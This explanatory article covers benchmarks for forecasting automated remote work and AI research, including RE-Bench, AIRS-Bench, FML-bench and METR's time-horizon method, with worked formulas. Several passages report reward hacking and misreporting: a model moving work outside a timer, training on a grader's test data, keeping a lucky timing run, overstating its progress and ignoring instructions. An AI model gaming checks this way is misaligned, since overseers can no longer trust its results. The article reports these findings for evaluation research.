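# Benchmarks for tracking progress toward remote-worker and AI-researcher automation

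## What are the two milestones, and why do they need benchmarks?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could do a remote job using the accounts, tools and instructions an employer would give an employee, with no more help than a new hire needs. An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do AI research and development as well as a human researcher, from choosing questions to interpreting results. Forecasters and AI companies use the two as milestones, partly because people disagree about what the older term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means.

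A drop-in remote worker would matter first for employment, since it could take over work that people now do through a screen. An automated AI researcher would matter for the pace of AI progress, because it would be improving the technology it runs on. Many forecasters expect this to set off very fast further progress, an "intelligence explosion". People would like some warning of both milestones, and the main attempt to provide it is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

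### Where the milestones come from

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) put both milestones at the centre of a forecast. He argued that the chatbots of the time lacked three things a useful colleague has: knowledge of the company, the ability to work on one problem for days, and the ability to use a computer the way a person does. A system with all three would look like a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, go through onboarding, message its colleagues, use the company's software, and spend weeks finishing a large project alone.

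A "drop-in" worker fits a position that already exists, so a firm can use it without rebuilding its workflows. Weaker systems are useful only after that rebuilding, which is slow and tedious. Aschenbrenner therefore thought that the economic value of AI might jump when drop-in workers arrived, while firms were still fitting the previous generation of systems into their work.

The same essay sets the bar for AGI at a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". Aschenbrenner describes that work as a loop of reading the literature, coming up with questions or ideas, implementing experiments to test them, and interpreting the results. All of this happens on a computer, so a system that could do every remote job could also do AI research. But a system might do excellent AI research and be bad at running a payroll, or handle routine office jobs for years before it had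 a research idea worth testing. Aschenbrenner argued that automating AI research would be enough to automate everything else, since automated researchers could then remove the remaining obstacles.

These descriptions are vivid but too imprecise to be good targets for measurement. They leave open how good the researcher must be, at what price, and with how much help from people. Later definitions were attempts to specify these things.

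### Stricter definitions

The strictest definition comes from the forecasts behind "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets two conditions for a superhuman coder. Using 5% of its computing power, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must complete the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any field in which the company has expertise. A company with 500 research engineers would need to run 15,000 such agents, which together would do the coding work of 450,000 engineers as good as its best. The definition covers writing the code for experiments, but not thinking of the experiments or deciding which to run first.

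The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks a more modest milestone than the group's earlier "AI 2027". The milestone is an automated coder, a system that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The test is a thought experiment in which the system replaces all the human coders in a present-day AI project. The system qualifies if the project moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, and if the system uses no more than 5% of the project's computing power. This definition drops the 30-fold multiples in the earlier one, so the two differ by a factor of at least 900 in raw coding labour, and a forecast for one milestone does not apply to the other.

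The AI Futures Project distinguishes a researcher from either coder by research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its "superhuman AI researcher" must be an automated coder and also match the research taste of the project's top human researcher. In the same model, the nearest equivalent for the remote-work milestone is a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The system need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

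OpenAI has set two goals for automating AI research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced them in October 2025: a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, and by March 2028 a fully autonomous AI researcher that can run independent research projects.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since given the intern goal a usable definition: a system that works under human direction on "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met this goal.

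The 2028 goal is less clearly defined. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company meant to build a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). Several descriptions have followed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* describes a system of many agents that tackles complex problems in mathematics, physics and biology on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the system would set its own research questions. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI describes a system that stays "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", and expects that by March 2028 AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research in tandem with its staff. A laboratory could meet that last description while its researchers still chose every project, which is far from full autonomy. Anyone judging in 2028 whether OpenAI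 has succeeded will first have to choose among these descriptions.

| Milestone | Work covered | Human standard | Cost and speed | Supervision | What a test can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | Any job that people can do remotely | A capable employee | Not stated | That of a new hire, then weeks alone | Samples of remote projects |
| AI researcher, as Aschenbrenner uses the term | The whole research loop | A researcher or engineer at a leading lab | Not stated | None | Implementing experiments; ideas only indirectly |
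| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | The company's best engineer | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of computing power | People choose and rank the experiments | Coding tasks, their speed and their price |
| Automated coder | All of a project's coding | Its whole coding staff, without AI | Equal overall pace, on 5% of computing power | No human coders | Coding tasks; hardly the replacement of a staff |
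| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined research tasks | A skilled researcher, for up to a few days | Not stated | Human direction | Most of it |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Research projects, including the questions | Not stated | Not stated | From "fully autonomous" to "in tandem", by source | Well-specified parts of projects |

For each of the testable entries, somebody can write the task down beforehand and find a person to compare with. The intern goal is the easiest to test because its definition includes the words "well-defined". The automated coder is hard to test because no company is going to dismiss all its programmers for a few months to see whether the work slows down.

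### The vocabulary of testing

Researchers usually test agents rather than language models alone. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work toward a goal over many steps. In a typical trial, the agent receives written instructions and a computer to work on, works until it finishes or runs out of time or budget, and submits a result.

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. It may tell the model to plan before acting, or have a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's work. Scaffolds can greatly affect performance. Aschenbrenner cites a benchmark of real software problems where GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, solved only a few on its own but several times as many with the scaffold of Devin, a coding product. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a poor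 score may be due to either.

To give the score a meaning, researchers collect a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of people who attempted the same task under stated conditions. People with eight hours for a research-engineering problem do far better than people with two, so the same agent can look superhuman or mediocre depending on which group it is compared with. The baseline also depends on how skilled the people are. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the forecasts behind that scenario, points out that a widely used set of timed tasks reflects the speed of competent professionals, whereas the superhuman coder must be faster than the best engineer at a leading lab. The critique concludes that progress on such tasks may overstate progress toward the milestone.

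Most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, meaning that a computer can check success quickly and automatically, for example by running tests on a piece of code. This leaves little room for dispute about scores. It also favours AI, because developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, by letting the model try many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. A comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) adds another reason: the very large tasks that agents do best are often easy to split among helpers who know little about the whole. Plenty of real work is neither easy to verify nor easy to split. There is no test to run on an essay about company strategy, and it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

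Finally, benchmarks become saturated, which means that systems solve nearly all the tasks and the scores no longer separate stronger systems from weaker ones. Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no highest possible score, so researchers have to pick a threshold for saturation. For one such benchmark, Lifland and Jurkovic chose roughly the level that the best human would reach on average. It is easy to read too much into saturation. Aschenbrenner, who is no sceptic about AI, expected every 2024 benchmark to become saturated, but thought this would mostly reflect how difficult it is to write hard enough tests.

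### From a score to a milestone

No one has a direct measure of either milestone, so forecasters extrapolate from trends they can measure. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, warns that this invites "streetlighting", or focusing on what is easy to measure. Training a small language model on new data is a convenient test. Coordinating five projects across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success, is closer to an AI researcher's job but makes a terrible test.

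O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, but its entry nearest to AI research has items as broad as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI instead breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective. The list also describes how humans organise research, and automated researchers might skip some of it, such as writing memos to one another. Still, the list lets a reader see which parts of the job a rising score covers.

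Getting from a score to a milestone takes a chain of inference with three stages: the task, the job and the whole organisation.

A high score on a task benchmark should mean that the agent can do the kind of work the benchmark samples as well as the people in the baseline. This fails if the agent has exploited a flaw in the scoring, or if the sampled tasks are tidier than is typical for that kind of work. For the automated AI researcher, research-engineering tests measure this ability by giving agents and human experts the same problems from AI development.

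An agent that can do the tasks in a job may still be unable to hold the job. Lifland and Jurkovic list what would still separate an agent that had saturated RE-Bench, a leading research-engineering test, from a superhuman coder. The agent would have to reliably complete projects that take people about a month. It would have to navigate a codebase of 500,000 lines, while the simpler projects have at most about 20,000. It would also have to work from a vague description of the goal without ready-made tests to catch its mistakes, handle several connected projects at once, learn the specialities of one company, and be fast and cheap. They also add an allowance for gaps that nobody has thought of.

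Two kinds of measure help show how close agents are to doing whole jobs rather than single tasks. Time horizons estimate how long a task an agent can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Indices of paid freelance and office work test agents on more realistic work, using projects that clients have paid for or tasks that professionals have modelled on their own work, and judge the results against a professional's. These indices come closest to testing a drop-in remote worker, but even realistic tasks leave out the context of the job they come from. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes this criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's large and expensive collection of realistic job tasks, noting that strong results on it have come without a matching effect on the economy.

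**Organisation.** Suppose that an agent really can hold one position. How much faster does the laboratory or firm then move? The usual tool here is Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If 90% of the work goes 30 times as fast, the whole goes only about 7.7 times as fast, because the other 10% now takes up most of the time. If 1% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can't go more than 100 times as fast, however much the other 99% improves. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* uses this case to argue that the slowest step governs a complex process.

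The formula's weak point is that it assumes a fixed mix of work. A caveat in the same argument is that a system with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could make up for slowness elsewhere, because it would need fewer experiments. Labour is also not the only limit on research. The AI Futures Project expects better coding to matter less and less as a laboratory runs short of computing power for its experiments, and OpenAI lists computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate as limits on its own research.

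None of the three families of instruments tests this last stage, because a benchmark can give an agent a task, or at most something resembling a job, but not a whole laboratory. Evidence about whole organisations has to come from other sources, mainly companies' records of their own work and experiments that measure uplift, the factor by which AI tools increase the speed or output of the people who use them.

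## How do research-engineering benchmarks compare agents with human experts?

The standard research-engineering benchmark is RE-Bench, published in November 2024 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Agents and human experts both work under a time limit, on computers with one or more GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and a program scores the results. RE-Bench has only seven problems, which METR calls environments. Each can take a skilled person a working day, so human comparisons quickly become expensive. METR also uses RE-Bench tasks when it estimates time horizons.

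### From instructions to score

In the Optimise LLM Foundry environment, the agent receives a working script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The script takes 300 seconds to run, and the agent has to make it faster. A decent programmer could probably speed it up somewhat within an hour, but finding many speedups and getting them to work together is difficult.

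A sensible agent starts by timing the parts of the script to find the slowest ones. It changes something, such as how the script loads data, then reruns the script and keeps the change if the total time has fallen. It repeats this until it runs out of time or ideas, then submits its fastest version for scoring.

A time in seconds can't be averaged with a result from another environment, such as Scaling Law Experiment, which concerns how a model's performance depends on its size and training. METR therefore uses a normalised score. The starting solution scores 0, and a reference solution written by a person scores 1. In its simplest form, the calculation is

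(result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The reference solution for Optimise LLM Foundry runs in 94 seconds, 206 seconds faster than the starting script. A version that takes 197 seconds makes half of that saving and scores 0.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time to 47 seconds. That saves 253 seconds, for a score of 253/206, or about 1.23.

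Applying the formula to the logarithm of the time instead, so that every halving counts equally, gives the same script a score of about 1.60. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the plain ratio of 94 seconds to 47. All three numbers describe the same script, so a statement that an agent is some percentage "better than the human" means little without the scale.

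A score of 1 marks the quality of the reference solution, not a typical expert's performance. An expert with a few hours may score well below 1 or exceed it. RE-Bench thus has two human standards. The reference solution sets the scale, and the experts' own attempts show what people score in a given time.

### How the time limit changes the winner

Agents from 2024 outscored human experts when given two hours per environment, but the experts scored higher with eight hours and with 32.

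Differences in how experts and agents work help explain the reversal. An expert who has never seen the code may need most of the first hour to read it, while an agent reads it in about a minute and has tried several changes before the expert has made one. Later, having read the code helps the expert, who also remembers which ideas failed and why, and builds each attempt on the last. The agents of 2024 gained much less from additional hours.

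There is also a choice about how to spend the hours. A budget of eight hours can pay for one eight-hour run, or for sixteen half-hour runs of which only the best counts. If a single short run has probability *p* of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent usually scores 0.3 in a half-hour run but has a one-in-ten chance of finding an idea that scores 0.8. In two hours it can make four runs, which gives it a 34% chance of scoring 0.8 at least once. In eight hours it can make sixteen runs, which raises the chance to 81%, and in 32 hours success is nearly certain. But its best score never rises above 0.8, because each run starts from scratch. An expert who scores 0 after two hours and 0.9 after eight would therefore trail the agent at two hours but beat it at eight.

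Giving the agent sixteen tries is realistic for tasks like speeding up a script, because a company could run sixteen copies of the agent and keep the best result. This requires a way to identify the best result. A scoring program can do that automatically for a script, but someone would have to judge sixteen competing explanations of a puzzling experiment.

The number of attempts can also change how an agent compares with human experts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on a test from the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics. The test supplies a small set of RNA sequences with measurements, and asks for predictions about other sequences and for new designs. Since 2018, Dyno has given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, with instructions to spend no more than two or three hours. The model made eight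 attempts, each with two hours of tool use. On prediction, its average score beat the 90th percentile of the human scores, which would place it among about the top six people. One of its eight attempts beat all 57. The average is the fairer comparison because each person had only one attempt.

Anthropic also let the model read reports of eight earlier attempts, with their scores, and gave it 24 hours of tool use. Anthropic does not compare those results with the human candidates' results because no candidate had such help.

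Repetition can do more harm when the measurement is noisy. An earlier Anthropic system card, published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a session in which the model was optimising a piece of code and ran about 160 further experiments, many of them reruns of identical code. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a lucky 7.473 as a new best. Taking the best of many runs rewards rerunning code until a lucky result appears, unless someone measures the winner again.

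### RE-Bench scores since 2024

The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported an average normalised score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its "Deep Think" mode and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, so both models did better on average than the human reference solutions. Because those solutions are fixed, the comparison doesn't show how the models would fare against experts given 32 hours. An average above 1 also doesn't mean that a model beat the reference solution in every environment, since a very good result in one can make up for a mediocre result in another.

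Google DeepMind uses the test as an early warning. It has defined "critical capability levels" for AI research, at which a model could speed up or automate the work enough that stronger safeguards would be needed. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro was substantially below the alert threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below it with a score of 1.27. The company evidently thinks that an agent can beat the reference solutions by a fair margin and still be some way from doing a researcher's job.

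### Other tasks, other human standards

RE-Bench's human comparison requires experts to spend hours on its tasks, which is one reason it is so small. Other benchmarks get a human standard with less effort by using existing contests or publications.

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Human comparison | How to read the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems | Experts under time limits, and a reference solution | 0 is the starting solution, 1 the reference |
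| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past Kaggle competitions | The people on each competition's leaderboard | Position relative to human entrants |
| PaperBench | Replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch | Machine-learning PhDs who tried some of the papers | Share of a detailed marking scheme fulfilled |
| AIRS-Bench | Match the best published results on 20 problems, without starting code | The best published result | 0 is the worst agent, 1 the published result |
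| FML-bench | Improve 18 existing research codebases | The published method in each codebase | 0 is no improvement, 1 the entire range of the measure |

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. Its leaderboards provide a large sample of people who wanted to win and often had weeks to work. However, old competitions and many of their winning solutions are public, so a language model may have been trained on them.

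OpenAI's PaperBench is closer to a job that researchers do, since they often begin a project by rebuilding someone else's method. But the original researchers have already found out whether the idea works, so the agent doesn't have to. CORE-Bench is a related but easier test in which the agent gets the original code and data and has to reproduce the published findings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a survey of such tests.

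AIRS-Bench sets a demanding standard because it compares agents with the best published results, each of which may rest on months of work by several groups. The agent has 24 hours on one GPU. It receives training data and test questions without the answers, and must write code that trains a model and submits predictions. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) obtained an average score of 0.729 with their best agent. Between them, that agent and a simpler version of it beat the published record on two of the 20 tasks. Both ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, so current AI can probably score higher than 0.729.

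AIRS-Bench scores agents using the logarithm of their distance from a perfect score. Suppose the worst agent on a task gets 50% of answers right, the published record is 95%, and a new agent gets 90%. In plain percentages, the new agent has covered 40 of the 45 points between the worst agent and the record, or 0.89. On the logarithmic scale it scores only 0.70, because its error rate is still twice that of the record. This scale is sensible for machine learning, where the last few points are usually the hardest to gain, but it makes a 0.7 on AIRS-Bench barely comparable to a 0.7 on RE-Bench.

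*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's improvement by the range between the worst and best theoretically possible values. An agent that raises a published method's accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore scores 0.10, and even perfect accuracy would score only 0.30. The top average among six research agents was 0.193, which is far below Gemini's 1.27 on RE-Bench but represents a substantial improvement on published methods. No people took the test, so the results don't show whether an expert with the same budget would have done better.

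FML-bench is more useful for comparing how agents use a limited number of experiments. All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and could run up to 100 experiments per task. The best of the six keeps a branching tree of ideas and returns to the most promising branches. A far simpler agent, which keeps a change if it helps and discards it otherwise, scored 0.192, within a thousandth of the best agent's score. The simple agent did well on tasks where small changes often helped, but got stuck where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple method and branches out when progress stops, and it outperformed both. Neither running time nor the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) had a significant association with the final result, so among these agents the amount of work mattered less than which changes they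 tried.

Developers can even have an agent improve a scaffold. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite a research agent's scaffold, test each version on tasks, and keep the rewrites that did better. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, while the underlying models stayed the same. On FML-bench, 22 of the MLE-bench competitions and two other tests, the final version matched or beat a scaffold that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

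In the same work, Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the task was meant to require. On a separate set of tasks that involved speeding up GPU code, the original agent did this 55% of the time. The rate fell to 32% over the eight days, and was 39% for the engineers' own scaffold. Even 32% is too high to trust an agent's self-measured speed-up without checking it. AIRS-Bench and FML-bench guard against part of the problem by hiding the final test score from the agent, which has to guide its search using results on other data.

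### What the tests leave out

In all of these benchmarks, a person has already chosen the question. Someone has decided that the fine-tuning script is worth speeding up, that seconds are the right measure, and that a day's work might achieve something. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that only works to raise a score can't learn to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or notice that an approach has failed and start again. When they gave agents two open research questions, the agents managed all of the engineering, but the resulting papers were clear rejections.

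Feedback is also unusually quick. FML-bench requires each trial to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, because 100 trials would otherwise take too long. Experiments at the frontier of AI research can use days or even decades of GPU time. An agent that can run only three experiments needs to be better at predicting which will work than one that can run 100.

Foster and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from better predictions. At each step, their agent on AIRS-Bench wrote 15 candidate solutions, and a language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to choose the one to run. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run pilot experiments before choosing, the score reached 0.729. Both versions needed about 15 hours to match what the unguided agent achieved in 24.

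To find the limit of this approach, they also ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept whichever did best on the hidden test, and counted only that candidate's run time against the agent. Even with this foresight, which no real agent could have, the result was no higher than 0.759. On small problems, then, always picking the best next experiment improves the result only modestly, because the agent can learn so much by trial and error. Picking well presumably matters much more when one experiment takes a month, but a benchmark with experiments that long would be prohibitively expensive.

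These tests also leave out decisions about large computing budgets. They typically allow one GPU for a day, whereas part of a senior researcher's job at a leading company is to decide which of several teams should get thousands of GPUs for the next few weeks. A bad decision there has more serious consequences than any mistake in RE-Bench can.

Research-engineering benchmarks also leave out working with colleagues. The agent has no one to ask, persuade or wait for, and nobody changes its goal partway through. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The weaknesses that staff reported included managing itself through a vague week-long task and understanding the organisation's priorities, both of which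 the benchmarks omit. The survey is tiny, and Anthropic suspects that fewer answers would have been favourable if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

METR reached a similar view when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In findings published by Anthropic, METR calls the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of objective feedback. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it specifically for similar tasks. It was below expert level at an open-ended research task and at judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively suspects that feedback in much AI research is scarcer and more expensive than in its evaluations.

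### What developers do when the tests saturate

Anthropic's research-engineering tests show how a comparison with human experts can stop being informative. For each task, the company set a score equivalent to a certain number of hours of skilled human work. The scores below come from the April 2026 system card, except those for GPU code, which come from *Section 2*, an online summary of the card.

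| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mark, in human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up GPU code (best result) | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training (average) | 34× | 51.91× | over 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (highest score) | 20.96 | 30.87 | over 12 = 4 hours |
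| Writing a new compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.83% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

The only task here on which Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold was building a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. In language-model training, the threshold is a fourfold speed-up, and the model achieved a 52-fold one. The scale can't convert that result into hours of human work. It could show that a weaker model had not yet matched a day of human work, but once a model is this far beyond the highest threshold, a higher score means only that it is better than the previous model.

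The high scores also needed more checking than before. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved all the real work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured almost nothing. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores, and people checked all the top-scoring runs by hand.

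By then Anthropic had stopped reporting tasks with a maximum score, because they no longer separated one generation of models from the next. For Mythos 5.1, five months later, it did not run the automated suite at all. Anthropic wants to know whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI is dramatically speeding up the company's progress. Its main evidence on replacement is now its employees' daily experience of working with the model. They found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions, and Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing them.

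To track overall progress, the company uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Saturation still affects the index, because most of its benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less certain. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, about 161, with margins of error several points wide, so the index barely distinguishes them.

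Anthropic has also built a harder test, CoBench, from real problems its engineers faced. The model receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past moment, and must find the cause of a fault that engineers later diagnosed. Another model grades its answer against the engineers' diagnosis. The material includes some of the clutter of a real workplace, but the problems all have known answers. Anthropic believes a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it cut its investigations short.

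When the judgement of people who use the model replaces a fixed test, outsiders can't repeat the assessment. When Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached its threshold for automated research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed and complained that such decisions come down to "vibes" in close cases, although he thinks most of them turn out well. Anthropic is less confident in its assessment than it used to be, and says this is partly because its most concrete tests are saturated. It has addressed part of the complaint by setting an 85% mark on CoBench in advance, but the problems come from its private records and nobody outside the company can run the test.

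## What is a time horizon, and how is it calculated?

Research-engineering tests each have their own scale, whereas METR's time horizon uses a unit that applies to any task, the time a human expert needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR's statistical model predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, more often on shorter tasks, and less often on longer ones.

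Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to compare very different models on one chart. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would score zero on a test hard enough for current agents, and current agents would score near the maximum on any test that GPT-2 could partly pass.

### Collecting tasks and timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps in a programmer's work and take one to 30 seconds each. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and come from HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench environments, which METR counts as eight hours each.

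| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a script that does it |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast by writing custom GPU code |

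Many benchmarks keep only the problems that current models fail, which makes the models look worse relative to people than they are. Kwa and colleagues didn't select their tasks this way.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The original study drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human completion time, so they estimated one.

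When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For *n* people with times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, this is

(*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If two people finish a task in one hour and a third takes eight, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, and it suits a method in which going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight.

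METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean. This excludes nearly half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. It then runs the agent on each task in the main suite about eight times in the original study, and six times under the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That comes to over a thousand runs, each with a limit on time and tokens.

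Both the budget and the scaffold could limit an agent's performance, so METR sometimes varies them. In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found that tokens beyond about five million helped only modestly. The model had a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programmers, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for that comparison.

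METR then scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks that give partial credit, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For example, an agent passes a RE-Bench environment if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. An agent that just misses the mark counts the same as one that achieved nothing.

METR also checks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR counts any run that passed by cheating as a failure. Counting cheating runs as passes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from two hours and 42 minutes to three hours and 50 minutes.

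### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. For a task of length *t*, the predicted probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Each agent has its own *h* and *β*. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) are (*t*/*h*)^*β*, so doubling the task length multiplies them by 2^*β*. An agent with a large *β* goes from reliably succeeding to failing nearly everything over a narrow range of task lengths.

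The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, which implies that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that this assumption roughly holds at most task lengths, but that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes.

To find *h* and *β*, METR looks for the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. In METR's account of the model, that means maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

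*w* × [*S* × log *p* + (1 − *S*) × log(1 − *p*)]

Here *S* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, and *p* is the probability of success that the curve predicts for that task. The weight *w* keeps families of similar tasks, such as HCAST's tasks on building crosswords of different sizes, from dominating the fit. Each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

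Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success rate, the bracketed term is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, so it doesn't need a separate experiment for each. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.77 and 1.

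METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own data. It samples families of tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. These intervals are wide, often running from half the central estimate to twice it, mainly because a different selection of tasks would produce a different estimate.

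Until March 2026, the fitting procedure also mistakenly included a term that penalised steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing this term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient example, though stronger models have since overtaken it. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR published a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for it, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR later gave the 80% horizon as 26 minutes.

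Putting the pair into the formula for the 80% horizon gives

25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Dividing by 137 and taking logarithms gives

*β* = log 4 / log(137/25) ≈ 0.8

Those two numbers fix the whole curve. For a task that takes an expert eight hours, or 480 minutes, the predicted probability of success is

1 / (1 + (480/137)^0.8) ≈ 0.27

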